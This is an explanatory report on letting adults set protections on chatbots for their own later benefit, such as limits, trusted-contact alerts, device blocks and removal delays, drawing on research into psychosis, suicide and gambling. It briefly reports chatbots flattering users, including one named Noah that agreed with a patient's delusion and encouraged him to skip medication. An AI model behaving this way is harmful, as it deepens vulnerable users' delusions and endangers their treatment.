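# Making self-chosen chatbot protections follow the user across accounts, devices and platforms without identity tracking

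## Self-chosen protections and the accounts they are tied to

A self-chosen protection is a limit on a chatbot's behaviour, or on access to it, that an adult sets for their own later benefit. It suits people whose judgement changes over time. Someone with bipolar disorder may be well in March but know from experience that they could have a manic episode by autumn, when a chatbot that agrees with everything could be harmful. While they are well, they can decide how they want the chatbot to treat them later. That decision is usually stored in the settings of one account with one provider (the company or person that runs a chatbot service) and applies only to that account. The obvious way to extend it to other accounts is to track the person, but people who worry about psychosis or suicide have good reason not to want companies keeping records of them.

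Many people could have a use for such limits. OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) puts that at half a million people, given more than 800 million weekly users. NPR (2026) estimated from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025 that over a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm. Neither figure shows how many of these users would want to commit to limits in advance.

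### What a person can set in advance

A protection can take several forms, and one person might combine them:

- a content limit, under which the chatbot keeps off a subject, such as methods of self-harm or a belief that has featured in the person's past delusions
- a time limit, such as no access after midnight
- a refusal to play certain roles, for instance a lover or a spirit guide
- standing instructions for a crisis, which tell the chatbot what to do when the person's own warning signs appear
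- an alert to someone the person has chosen

Ordinary software around a chatbot's language model can enforce some protections, such as by counting hours or switching off a feature. OpenAI already offers controls of this kind for teenagers. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and disable voice and image tools, according to the ConsumerAffairs article *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The same software could let adults set limits for themselves.

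Content limits, refused roles and standing instructions mostly depend on the model following them in every message, which is less dependable. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), point out that OpenAI has acknowledged weaker safeguards in longer conversations. In a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm that the company published in October 2025, its August model gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew, while its October model was steadier. Both models are now old, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so a standing instruction would have to keep working for far more than 40 turns.

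Someone who sets a content limit also has to choose what happens when the conversation reaches it. Usually the chatbot gives a hard refusal and stops. The same paper draws on research into psychotherapy, where imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and into crisis lines, where a dropped call can interrupt a person who was calming down. This evidence is indirect, and the paper acknowledges that it does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. But it suggests that people writing their own limits should specify a gentler ending than a hard refusal.

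Psychiatry has a longer history with arrangements like these. In an advance directive, a patient sets down while well how they want services to treat them in a later crisis. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, adds a clause in which the patient predicts that they will refuse admission or treatment when ill, and asks professionals to override the refusal. The name refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the sirens sang. The debate over such clauses dates from the 1980s, according to King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*, and the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects involuntary treatment altogether. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 50 articles, which found that the most common dispute is about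 autonomy. Supporters think the clause protects the plans the patient made while well, while critics think it gives psychiatrists more power to overrule what the patient wants now. Stephenson and colleagues add a first case report, on a woman with bipolar disorder whom they call Jessica, and read her experience as support for the clause, though she is one patient. Jessica expected that her unwell self "can't even compute what's in the plan". In England and Wales, where she lives, the law does not back self-binding, so the clause is a request that should inform professionals but does not bind them.

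*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chatbots. The preprint concerns people whose delusions seemed to grow in conversation with an AI, and it proposes personalised instruction protocols, reflective check-ins, digital advance statements and escalation safeguards. According to Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, the patient writes the instruction protocol, ideally with a clinician, as part of a "digital safety plan". It lists the recurring themes of earlier delusions and the early warning signs in the patient's thinking, mood and behaviour, and it gives the AI permission to step in gently if the pattern returns. The patient can also write themselves an anchoring message for the chatbot to bring up when they seem to be losing touch with reality. A conference abstract also titled *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls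 and colleagues, 2026) describes digital advance statements as a way to build relapse prevention into the AI's behaviour.

The template for Jessica's document similarly asks patients to describe how they think, talk and behave once they have lost the capacity to decide, so that a professional who has never met them can recognise the state. But in England two doctors and a specially approved mental health professional have to agree before they can detain anyone. A chatbot would judge from text, and Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, since two people can write much the same thing while one is agitated and the other settled. A list of personal warning signs should help, but it is unclear how much.

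The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. The preprint drew on 17 cases from news articles and called for urgent trials designed with help from patients and clinicians. Augustin and colleagues record that the journal version, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, covers 20 media-reported cases and still recommends digital advance statements. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) proposed the related idea of "prosocial advance directives", based on the principle that patients should understand and shape their own care.

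Clinicians can already help patients set protections without the chatbot provider's involvement. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the treatment of a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. Noah agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. He and the clinical team wrote a safety plan under which he would delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks, and seek company in a peer group that met in person. Over about three months his delusions loosened and his chatbot use fell, but he had also switched to long-acting injections, so nobody can tell how much the plan contributed. He and the people around him kept to the plan, but nothing in it, as the report describes it, would have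 stopped him from turning the memory back on or starting afresh somewhere else.

### Trusted Contact

The best-documented protection that adults can switch on today is an alert, the last type in the list. OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026, for users aged 18 and over (19 in South Korea). It extends an existing system, which alerted parents when a teenager with a linked account showed signs of acute distress, to adults.

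The user first names one adult in the settings menu, giving an email address and, optionally, a phone number. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline or don't respond in time, the user can choose someone else.

From then on, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests some opening lines. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that if the user has received no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out.

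If the reviewers think the danger may be real, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It includes the user's name, the fact that suicide came up in a worrying way, and a request to check in, but no part of the conversation. OpenAI warns that an alert may not accurately reflect how the person feels, and that the feature does not replace emergency services.

The trusted contact feature works only within OpenAI accounts. Each eligible personal account can have one trusted contact, and the shared workspaces that employers and universities run do not have the feature. The user can remove the contact at any time by opening the settings, selecting the removal option and confirming, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. OpenAI mentions no waiting period, though the contact does get a brief notice of the removal. Leaving is slower for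 the contact. Someone who has accepted the role has to write to customer support, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* allows up to a week for the removal to take effect.

NPR tried ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in September 2026 and had trouble finding it. The reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never received a prompt about it, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A producer who was new to ChatGPT then set up an account, and nothing during sign-up mentioned the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of a different app, and it did not confirm that the feature existed until she questioned it further. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that the company was working on it. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up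 when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

That is a poor moment to ask. Pendse and colleagues review research showing that distress makes new information harder to take in and reflect on. They also cite an interview study in which none of the participants had first come to a chatbot for mental health support, and several had wanted help with programming. Sign-up is therefore likely to be one of the calmer moments in a person's use of a chatbot. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally the company would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. In focus groups she ran with people who have lived with suicidal thoughts, participants asked for something like this, which would let them name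 a contact while they were thinking clearly.

Nobody knows whether the alerts help. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, wants to see research before she believes the feature saves lives. She also pointed out that people seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which could discourage them from naming anyone.

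Other leading chatbots do not appear to offer adults anything comparable. Meta announced alerts in July 2026, but they go to the parents of teenagers, as ABC News reported in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). A smaller provider may offer something similar, or a chatbot may have a setting that journalists have not reported. Even so, if an adult uses two chatbots, a contact named in one will probably not be alerted about conversations in the other.

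### The ways out

A person who has set up a protection in one account can bypass it without technical skill, and sometimes without intending to. There are five main ways this happens.

| Exit | What becomes of a setting in the first account | What it would take to close the exit |
|---|---|---|
| A second account with the same provider | The new account starts without it | The provider connects the two accounts |
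| Use without logging in | The service meets a visitor with no settings | The provider recognises the visitor some other way, or protects every anonymous visitor |
| Another device | It follows if the person logs in to the same account, but a lock on the first device stays behind | A lock on each device, or a protection that does not depend on the device |
| Another provider | The other company knows nothing of it | The companies share a list, or obey the same message from the user's side |
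| A model run on one's own computer | No provider takes part in the conversation | Something on that computer enforces the limit |

Changing devices doesn't affect Trusted Contact as long as the person logs in to the same account, but it defeats a block installed on a single phone. Using a service logged out is the clearest case of withholding, which means escaping a protection by not presenting whatever triggers it. Besides using one of the five exits, the person can simply cancel the protection. A removal delay, which is a fixed wait between asking for a protection to end and its ending, can slow this down, but OpenAI describes none for Trusted Contact.

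To close the first two exits, a provider would ordinarily use identity linkage, which means connecting several accounts, devices or visits to one person. It might compare phone numbers, payment details or traces that a device leaves behind. Two visits are unlinkable when nobody can tell that the same person made them. Unlinkable visits protect someone who wants to ask about suicide without leaving a record, but they also let someone avoid a limit they set last month. A protection that covers both visits must either work without identifying the visitor or give up some of that privacy.

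### Robustness and cost

Very different designs can be compared on robustness, meaning which ways around a protection they block and for how long, and on privacy, meaning who learns what about whom.

Trusted Contact scores low on robustness. It closes only one of the five exits, the change of device, because the setting belongs to the account and applies wherever the person logs in to it. The other four stay open, and even within the account the user can remove the protection. The contact is notified if that happens, which adds a little friction, since a friend who understands what the notice might mean could call and ask. The warning before each alert is fair to the user, who learns that a stranger may read the conversation, but it weakens the protection by showing them which account to avoid next time.

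How much this matters depends on what people in crisis do. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that distress makes people more likely to act out of habit. If so, many would keep using their usual account, and a protection on that account would still reach them even if it were easy to get around. Others will look for a way around it, especially if they fear being a burden or don't want anyone to interfere. No published figures show how many Trusted Contact users fall into each group.

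The loss of privacy is moderate and affects both the user and the contact. OpenAI's systems scan conversations for signs of danger, and its reviewers may read a flagged conversation. The contact learns the user's name and email address from the invitation, and may later learn that the user has talked about suicide. OpenAI receives the contact's name, email address and possibly phone number before the contact, who may never have used ChatGPT, has agreed to anything. It may also record whether the contact accepted, declined or withdrew.

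## Why a signal the user can withhold does not bind

A person's phone or browser could carry their chosen protection across accounts by sending every chatbot a signal, a short machine-readable message specifying which protection to apply. No company would need to know who they were. This works only as long as the person wants it to. In a crisis, they may switch the signal off or use a device that never sends one. The service then receives nothing, just as it does from people who never chose a protection, so it can't tell that this person had chosen one.

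Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10,000 of whom have opted in to a protection, and 2,000 of those later withhold the signal. The service still protects the other 8,000, but it cannot tell from the missing signal which users are among the 2,000 and which are among the 990,000 who never opted in. About one in 500 of the users who send no signal has opted in.

Proof of age doesn't have this weakness, because adults who want adult material have a reason to show that they are over 18. A service can therefore treat anyone who shows no proof as a child, and a 15-year-old gains nothing by withholding it. Users have the opposite incentive with a self-chosen protection, because a chatbot will do more for a person in crisis who hides the protection.

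### Three answers and who pays for them

The approach that burdens other people least is to make the signal hard to switch off. The person installs something on their device that attaches the signal to every request and that they can't quickly remove. Nobody who didn't opt in has to do anything. But the service still can't tell why a signal is missing, so this protects the person only on devices they have set up this way.

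A service could instead check every visitor against a list of people who have asked for protection, so that hiding a signal would achieve nothing. But all 1,000,000 users would then have to identify themselves, which would burden 99 people who never opted in for each person who did. A plain signal already covered 8,000 of the people who opted in, so the service would be identifying 990,000 others to reach the remaining 2,000, or 495 for each additional person protected.

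The remaining option is for every visitor to present a proof of absence, which shows that they are not on the list. The proof can hide the visitor's identity from the service, as *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) showed for blocklists. A listed person can't produce the proof, and the service applies the protection to anyone who arrives without it. The 990,000 don't have to name themselves, but they still need a credential, a device to keep it on and an issuer willing to give them one. If a phone can produce the proof in the background, most people may hardly notice it. But someone with a very old phone or no identity documents could fail the check and get a limit they never asked for.

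### Refusal or a protective default

Under either kind of universal check, the service has to decide what to do with a visitor who presents nothing. Refusing them is simple and hard to get around, but it turns away people who have lost a phone, or who came to the chatbot late at night because they couldn't face telling anyone they knew. The alternative is a protective default, where the service provides the protected version unless the user proves that it isn't required.

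OpenAI already runs something like this for age. Its *Building towards age prediction* said that when the company wasn't confident of someone's age, it would default to the under-18 version and give adults ways to prove they were older. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, software now estimates age from signals such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. If it predicts that an adult may be under 18, the account stays open with teenage protections, which the adult can lift by giving an outside company, Persona, a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Even so, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults resented having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had got their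 age wrong.

An age check would not work for self-chosen protections, because an adult in crisis would still pass it. The user would need recent proof that they are not on the list of people who have chosen protections. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, which is sensible because an adult remains an adult. But people can join the list at any time, so a proof from last year would not show that they are still off it.

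A default would also have to be generic. It could rule out romantic role-play or suggest a break after an hour, but it couldn't include one patient's early warning signs or the name of their trusted contact. The stricter it was, the more people would need it lifted. Even if the default were mild enough that only a tenth of the 990,000 minded, 99,000 people would have to prove they weren't on the list, or roughly ten for each person who had opted in. A ban on discussing suicide would require many more people to prove this, including nurses, novelists and people who had lost a relative.

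If the provider tried to guess who was withholding a signal, as OpenAI guesses users' ages, it would probably flag far more people wrongly than correctly. Suppose its software identified 90% of the 2,000 people withholding a signal and wrongly flagged only 5% of those who had never opted in. It would flag 1,800 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, more than 27 mistakes for each correct flag. Real software would probably do worse, because opting in last spring may leave no trace in how someone writes today.

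### Starting afresh

A proof of absence shows only that a particular credential is not on the list. If a listed person can get a new credential in five minutes, they can use it to pass the check. The issuer therefore has to limit each person to one credential. Because people lose phones, the issuer also needs a way to replace a lost credential and transfer any protection to the new one.

When an issuer can't be sure that an applicant is new, it could delay activating the new credential. If that delay is at least as long as the wait for removing a protection, applying for a new credential is no faster than asking to leave the list. Applicants who really are new would get the protected version in the meantime, which is tolerable for a day but much less so for six months.

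### How long removal should take

None of this helps if the user can cancel the protection instantly, so removal has to be delayed. The same delay should apply to loosening a limit, but tightening one can take effect immediately.

There are good reasons to let adults drop a limit without delay. It respects what they want now, nobody gets stuck, and people may be more willing to try a limit they can drop. Limits that people can undo may still change their habits. Brookings' *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* describes a randomised trial in which 89% of the people offered a tool for limiting their own social media use chose to set limits, and those offered it cut their use significantly and persistently. However, changes to a limit in that tool took effect only the next day. The trial also concerned everyday overuse, where people are in much the same state of mind when they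 set a limit as when they reach it, unlike someone who reaches it during mania or acute suicidal distress.

A delay of a day or so is meant to outlast a dangerous peak. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days they answered questions several times a day, sometimes in bursts with ten minutes between questions. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent at one moment predicted later intent for two to three hours, while the desire to die remained predictive for 20 hours. A 24-hour delay would therefore outlast most single peaks.

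But people differed in how often the peaks came and how long they lasted, and a delay that starts during one peak could run out during another. It would be safer for the service to ask again when the wait ends and keep the protection unless the person confirms. In *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, several users of Sweden's national service thought it a problem that they could gamble as soon as their exclusion lapsed, and participants wanted a more deliberate way of ending it.

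McInnis, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide prevention and mood disorders*, proposed a list for people who want gun shops to refuse to sell to them, and asked whether an exclusion that a person can revoke is just a waiting period. It more or less is if revoking it takes effect after a short delay. That may be enough when the danger passes within a day, but a manic episode can last for weeks.

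Jessica, whose self-binding directive Stephenson and colleagues studied, would probably have waited out a short delay. She went along with the directive early in her relapse, but as the mania grew she rejected it, arguing that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count instead. Her claim was partly true, because she had become depressed during the drafting, but the clinicians had postponed a meeting until she recovered. They could check her claim against a note in her own words about that recovery and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity. Software that counts down a delay can't assess such an argument. Almost a year after her detention, Jessica was well again and said professionals should follow the wishes she had recorded when well.

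Her case favours a fixed term, such as six months, during which the person can't end the protection. Gambling research gives this some support. In the Swiss survey *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, people who returned after a short exclusion had improved less than those who stayed excluded, and problems eased substantially only after about six months. However, people choose when to come back, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared 4,887 people who excluded themselves from a poker site with 4,451 similar players who had not. Exclusions shorter than three months had lasting effects across the whole sample but no significant effect on the heaviest players. These studies are about breaking a habit, so they are more relevant to someone who spends all night with a companion chatbot than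 to someone trying to get through a suicidal evening.

A fixed term can trap a person whose considered view has changed. Stephenson and colleagues note that some people with bipolar disorder value mania as part of who they are, and question why one version of a person should have authority over another. Someone who barred a chatbot from discussing their old delusions might also be well a year later and want help writing about them. Jessica was satisfied with the self-binding clause but wanted to revise other parts of her document. Long terms can also put people off signing up. Gamblers in the German interview study *‘We are not the ones to blame’* thought one limited exclusion was too short for people with serious problems, but saw an unlimited one that was hard to revoke as a deterrent.

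Being locked out of chatbots is more harmful than being locked out of gambling, because people need chatbots for work and study. Someone could lose their job if they went six months without any chatbot, but they would give up little under a six-month ban on romantic role-play. It therefore makes sense to set the delay separately for each limit and let people choose its length while they are well, with the longest delays reserved for the narrowest limits.

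### Whether slowing people down does any good

Anyone determined enough can wait out a short delay or find a way around it. A protection that only slows people down can still be useful, unless their intentions always outlast the delay or they reliably go somewhere else instead. Research on suicide and gambling provides evidence on both conditions.

Suicidal intentions often don't last. In one study of people aged 13 to 34 who had survived a suicide attempt, nearly half had deliberated for less than 20 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge’s new suicide barrier works* (2026). Survivors may not be typical, since people who plan for longer may be more likely to die. But the article also cites a 1978 study by Richard Seiden, who traced 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide at the bridge. About 90% were still alive or had died of natural causes,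 many of them decades later.

Some American states make buyers wait between buying a gun and collecting it, which is a fairly clean test of delay. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county death records from 1959 to 2019 to compare changes in states that introduced a wait with changes in states that hadn't. They estimate that waiting periods cut firearm suicides by 12%, and that longer waits have a larger effect. They also report a 37% fall among white people, who account for most firearm suicides, which is hard to reconcile with a 12% fall overall. When states repealed their waits, suicides by other methods rose by more than firearm suicides did, which the loss of a gun delay can't easily explain. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that adoption and repeal gave different results, and that other policies introduced at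 the same time may have contributed.

Other estimates differ in size but also show a reduction. A study by Arnold and Priestley, summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Powell's *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026) used weighted combinations of other states to estimate what would have happened if Wisconsin had not abolished its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. It found that handgun suicides rose by about 30% over the next four years, or 0.11 deaths per 100,000 people. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and excludes suicides by other methods. The underlying literature is also weak. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, rated five of the six reviews on firearms as critically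 low in quality. Delay seems likely to have a modest benefit, but the figures for gun purchases can't be assumed to apply to chatbots, where a conversation may do harm gradually and may also do good.

Gambling websites are closer to chatbots, because the delay interrupts a long session at a screen. Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator, already imposed a 90-second break after about an hour of continuous play. In spring 2020 it took part in an experiment that randomly gave some customers a break of 5 or 15 minutes instead. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) analyses 12,510 of the 23,234 players in the data, those who had received breaks both before and during the experiment.

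The 15-minute break had its greatest effect on players who usually rushed back, whom the researchers had expected to be the most impatient with a long break. The time these players stayed away after the break ended increased by 1,863% relative to the control group, compared with 966% for less hurried players. The percentages are so large partly because these players had been returning almost at once. Most of the effect disappeared when the experiment ended, and only people who had sat through more than nine long breaks kept some of it.

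A longer break had more effect on the day, but no more effect afterwards. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, studied British online casino players who had to stop for 60 minutes. After the break, 44.9% placed no more bets that day, but the break made no difference to gambling the next day. Very short pauses are easy to sit out. A participant in the German focus groups reported in *‘Out of sight, out of mind’* said five minutes was just long enough to go to the toilet or get something to eat. A chatbot that paused for 15 minutes after an hour might similarly help some people stop for the night, but it would have to do so every night. Gamblers also have their losses to think about during a break, while someone absorbed in a conversation may have no such prompt to stop.

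Evidence from bridges is reassuring about the risk that people will go elsewhere. Suicides at the Golden Gate Bridge averaged 30 a year before work on its barrier began. The Los Angeles Times reports that they were down 73% by the end of 2024, the year workers completed the barrier, and 87% a year later. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled ten studies of bridges and found 84% fewer suicides where there were barriers. The suicide rate at nearby sites rose by only 1%, although the margin of error runs from a 15% fall to a 20% rise. Barriers at cliffs seemed to reduce suicides less, and that result could be due to chance.

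However, a bridge barrier does more than slow people down, and the next bridge may be miles away. Arnold and Priestley found that gun waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because people nearer the border could buy a gun in the other state. In the Norsk Tipping experiment, Hopfgartner and colleagues couldn't see whether players spent the 15-minute wait on another company's site. Someone whose usual chatbot makes them wait can open a different one in seconds, so a delay is much more likely to work if it applies to many services.

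## Blocks and locks installed on the device

A limit set on a phone, such as no chatbots after midnight, can cover many companies' chatbots without any of the companies knowing about it, because the phone has to run each app or load each website. Opening a new account doesn't get around the limit, as Gamban, which makes gambling-blocking software, points out about its own product. Logging out doesn't either. But the person who set the limit also owns the phone, so how long the limit lasts depends mainly on who can undo it.

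### Four ways to block

The simplest block is an app limit in the phone's operating system, which counts the minutes someone spends in an app and closes the app when the limit is reached. A domain filter blocks connections instead. Before a phone can reach a website or an app's server, it has to look up the domain name to get a numerical address. The filter checks the name against a list and withholds the address if the name is on it, so the connection fails.

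A browser extension is a program that runs inside the browser and can read, hide or change the pages the user lets it access. A management profile is a set of rules that an administrator puts on a device, which can include a list of permitted apps, a domain filter and a ban on removing the profile. Employers and schools use these profiles on phones they hand out.

| Method | What it can see | Where the data goes | Who holds the key |
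|---|---|---|---|
| App limit | Which apps the person uses and for how long | It stays with the phone's own system, which may share it with the person's other devices | The user, or a friend who chose the passcode |
| Domain filter | The names of the services the device contacts, but no messages | Nowhere if the list is on the device; otherwise to the company that does the lookups | The user, a timer or the filter's maker |
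| Browser extension | Any page the user lets it read, including conversations | It can stay in the browser or go to the extension's maker | Usually the user |
| Management profile | Settings and installed apps, plus domain names if it includes a filter | To whoever runs the management system | The administrator, who could be a friend or a company |

The privacy of a domain filter depends almost entirely on where the lookup happens. A company that does the lookups can record every service the device contacts, which might include a suicide helpline or a psychiatric clinic. A management profile is the hardest of the four protections to remove, but it gives someone else a lot of control over the phone, sometimes including the ability to erase it. Apple's App Store rules forbid apps of this kind from selling their users' data or disclosing it to third parties, but the rules offer little protection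 against a controlling partner who has volunteered to be the administrator.

### What Apple and Google let adults lock

Screen Time, Apple's built-in system for limiting apps, lets adults lock their own settings with a four-digit passcode separate from the one that opens the phone, according to Apple's *How to set a Screen Time passcode on your iPhone or iPad*. With this passcode set, they can block apps completely during chosen hours. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* says that they then need the passcode to get another 15 minutes, an hour or the rest of the day. Since iOS 26, users can also set an app's daily limit to zero, according to Tech Lockdown, which sells blocking tools.

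Someone who sets their own Screen Time passcode can still remove the lock, even if they forget the passcode. Apple's *Change your Screen Time passcode on an iPhone or iPad* explains how the owner can reset it after proving who they are, and mentions no waiting period. The phone may also ask for the Apple Account that the person registered for recovery. The lock is therefore harder to remove if a friend chooses the passcode and registers their own account. AppBlock's *How to block Settings or Screen Time on iPhone* also recommends asking a friend to set the passcode.

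But the friend has to be there in person. Tech Lockdown's *iOS 26.4 Update* (2026) notes that most restrictions now need the passcode to switch on as well as off, so someone who feels a relapse coming would have to wait for their friend to tighten a limit.

Adults can also use blockers made by other companies. Apple's *What's new in Screen Time API* (Etefia, 2022) explains that iOS 16 opened Screen Time's tools to adults acting for themselves. Users choose what to block from a menu that, according to Apple's *Family Controls*, doesn't reveal their choices to the blocker. The blocker receives a coded token for each app or website instead of its name, so someone can block a chatbot without telling the blocker's maker which one.

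Apple stops children from deleting a blocker that a parent has approved, but doesn't apply this restriction to adults. Until iOS 26.4, adults could also withdraw a blocker's permission with their own face or phone passcode. Tech Lockdown found that the Screen Time passcode can now protect that permission, although not by default. A developer reported on Apple's forum that the new lock was incomplete (*iOS 26.4 asks for Face ID instead of Screen Time passcode*). iOS 26.4 also lets blockers request data about the apps and websites people use. Another developer complained that once an app includes this option, its users must grant full access or none (*No way for users to only approve Screen Time without data access*).

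The controls that Apple (2026) announced for iOS 27, such as time allowances and approval of new websites, are all for parents.

Google's tools for adults are easier to undo. According to Google's *Manage how you spend time on your Android phone with Digital Wellbeing*, a person who has reached an app's daily limit can delete the timer and keep using the app. Android 17 added Pause Point, which makes the user wait ten seconds before a distracting app opens. The user must restart the phone to turn Pause Point off. Android Authority's *Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the feature was available only on the newest Pixel phones.

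Android 17 also has stronger controls that can block an app entirely or lock the phone at night behind a PIN. Google's *New expanded Android parental controls to support families around the world* describes them only as tools for parents and doesn't mention adults who might want a friend to set the PIN.

People who don't want to ask a friend to hold the key can use a block that ends on a timer or let a company hold the key. GambleAware, a British charity, recommends the free gambling blocker BetBlocker, whose users choose in advance how long the block lasts. Gamban's blocks run from six months to five years. Talbot (2018), in *Evaluating online blocking software*, found that users of some gambling blockers had to contact the developer for a removal key. One package tried to reinstall itself, and another restarted the computer after repeated attempts to reach blocked sites. Developers sometimes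 argued with customers who had genuine reasons to end the block early. A company that held the keys for chatbot users would have similar arguments, sometimes with people during a manic episode.

### Blocking a chatbot or changing its answers

All these locks can block access to a chatbot entirely or at certain hours, which is all a domain filter can do. It can't enforce a content limit, a refused role or standing instructions for a crisis, because it works the same way whether the person wants help with a spreadsheet or wants the chatbot to agree that their neighbours are spies.

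Software has to read the conversation to change a chatbot's answers. A browser extension can do this on a chatbot's website. It is harder inside a chatbot's own app because phones generally prevent one app from reading another. The tool would need special permission, or the phone's maker would have to build it. The software could check each reply before showing it, hide anything on subjects the person had ruled out, and display the anchoring message they wrote while well. It could also add their standing instructions to each message they send, but the provider would then receive them.

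Simple blocks are becoming easier to make. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, iOS 27 lets people create a Safari extension by describing it. Someone could perhaps ask for one that hides a chatbot's page after midnight, though they could presumably remove it just as easily.

If the software sends the conversation to a server to be checked, a second company receives everything the person told the chatbot. But the server can run a large model, which should be better at following a long conversation. If the software checks the conversation on the device, the text doesn't have to go to anyone else, and the person's list of warning signs can also stay there. But the model has to be small enough to run on the phone, and many phones will be too old to run it. For example, iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, while Apple's new conversational assistant, Siri AI, needs at least an iPhone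 15 Pro.

Apple's software already checks images on the device and blurs those that appear to contain nudity. In iOS 27, it will also blur gore and violence for children. iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* notes that Apple extended a version of the nudity check to all users in iOS 17. Apple had planned to alert parents if a child under 13 chose to view a blurred picture, but it dropped the alerts before launch because abusive caregivers might react badly. The same risk applies to software that reports an adult's conversations to a partner or relative.

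Conversations are also harder to check than pictures, which the software can assess one at a time. A delusion may grow over hundreds of messages that each look harmless. Small on-device models would probably miss some delusions and interrupt people who were only writing a novel.

### What happened with gambling blockers

Gambling software offers the closest evidence on self-imposed device blocks, though it only covers blocking access. Talbot's team tested six packages on 2,417 websites linked to British gambling licences. The three packages made for gambling all blocked the largest operators, but their coverage of the full list varied:

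- The weakest blocked 58.5% of the sites.
- Another blocked 69.7%, but only of roughly the first tenth of the list, because it kept restarting the computer.
- The best blocked about 95% after an update, having managed between 60% and 72% before it.

The gambling packages also blocked 80–90% of the illegal and offshore sites tested. Two of the three general filters blocked about 60% of the licensed sites, and the third blocked 0.6%. At least one of these filters seemed to block addresses containing "gambl" or "bet", so it also blocked some sites that offer help with gambling. A filter that blocked addresses containing "chat" could similarly cut someone off from a crisis charity's online chat.

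These tests are eight years old and mostly took place on desktop computers. Building a list for chatbots would probably be harder, because most countries have no register of licensed chatbots to start from.

Talbot also collected 41 survey responses and interviewed nine people about their gambling. Some never tried to get past the software because they assumed it would stop them. Others said the hassle gave them time to think or that they got bored of trying. Some found another way to gamble. Talbot asked for care in publicising the software's gaps, because people can be deterred just by believing that it blocks everything.

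More recent figures show that many determined users get past a blocker. *Understanding Recovery Among Gambling Blocking Software Users* (Gainsbury, Chandrakumar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 156 people who used BetBlocker. They had used it for 202 days on average, and most had chosen the longest block, five years. Even so, 62% had gambled online while using it, 12 times on average, and they rated the ease of doing so at 6 out of 10. Participants still gave the software 4 out of 5 for helping them control or stop their gambling. Their suggestions included longer or permanent blocks, making the software harder to remove, and requiring a conversation with its maker before removal.

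These answers are consistent, since someone who used to gamble every night and has broken through a block 12 times in 202 days may be doing much better. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether respondents would have cut down without a block.

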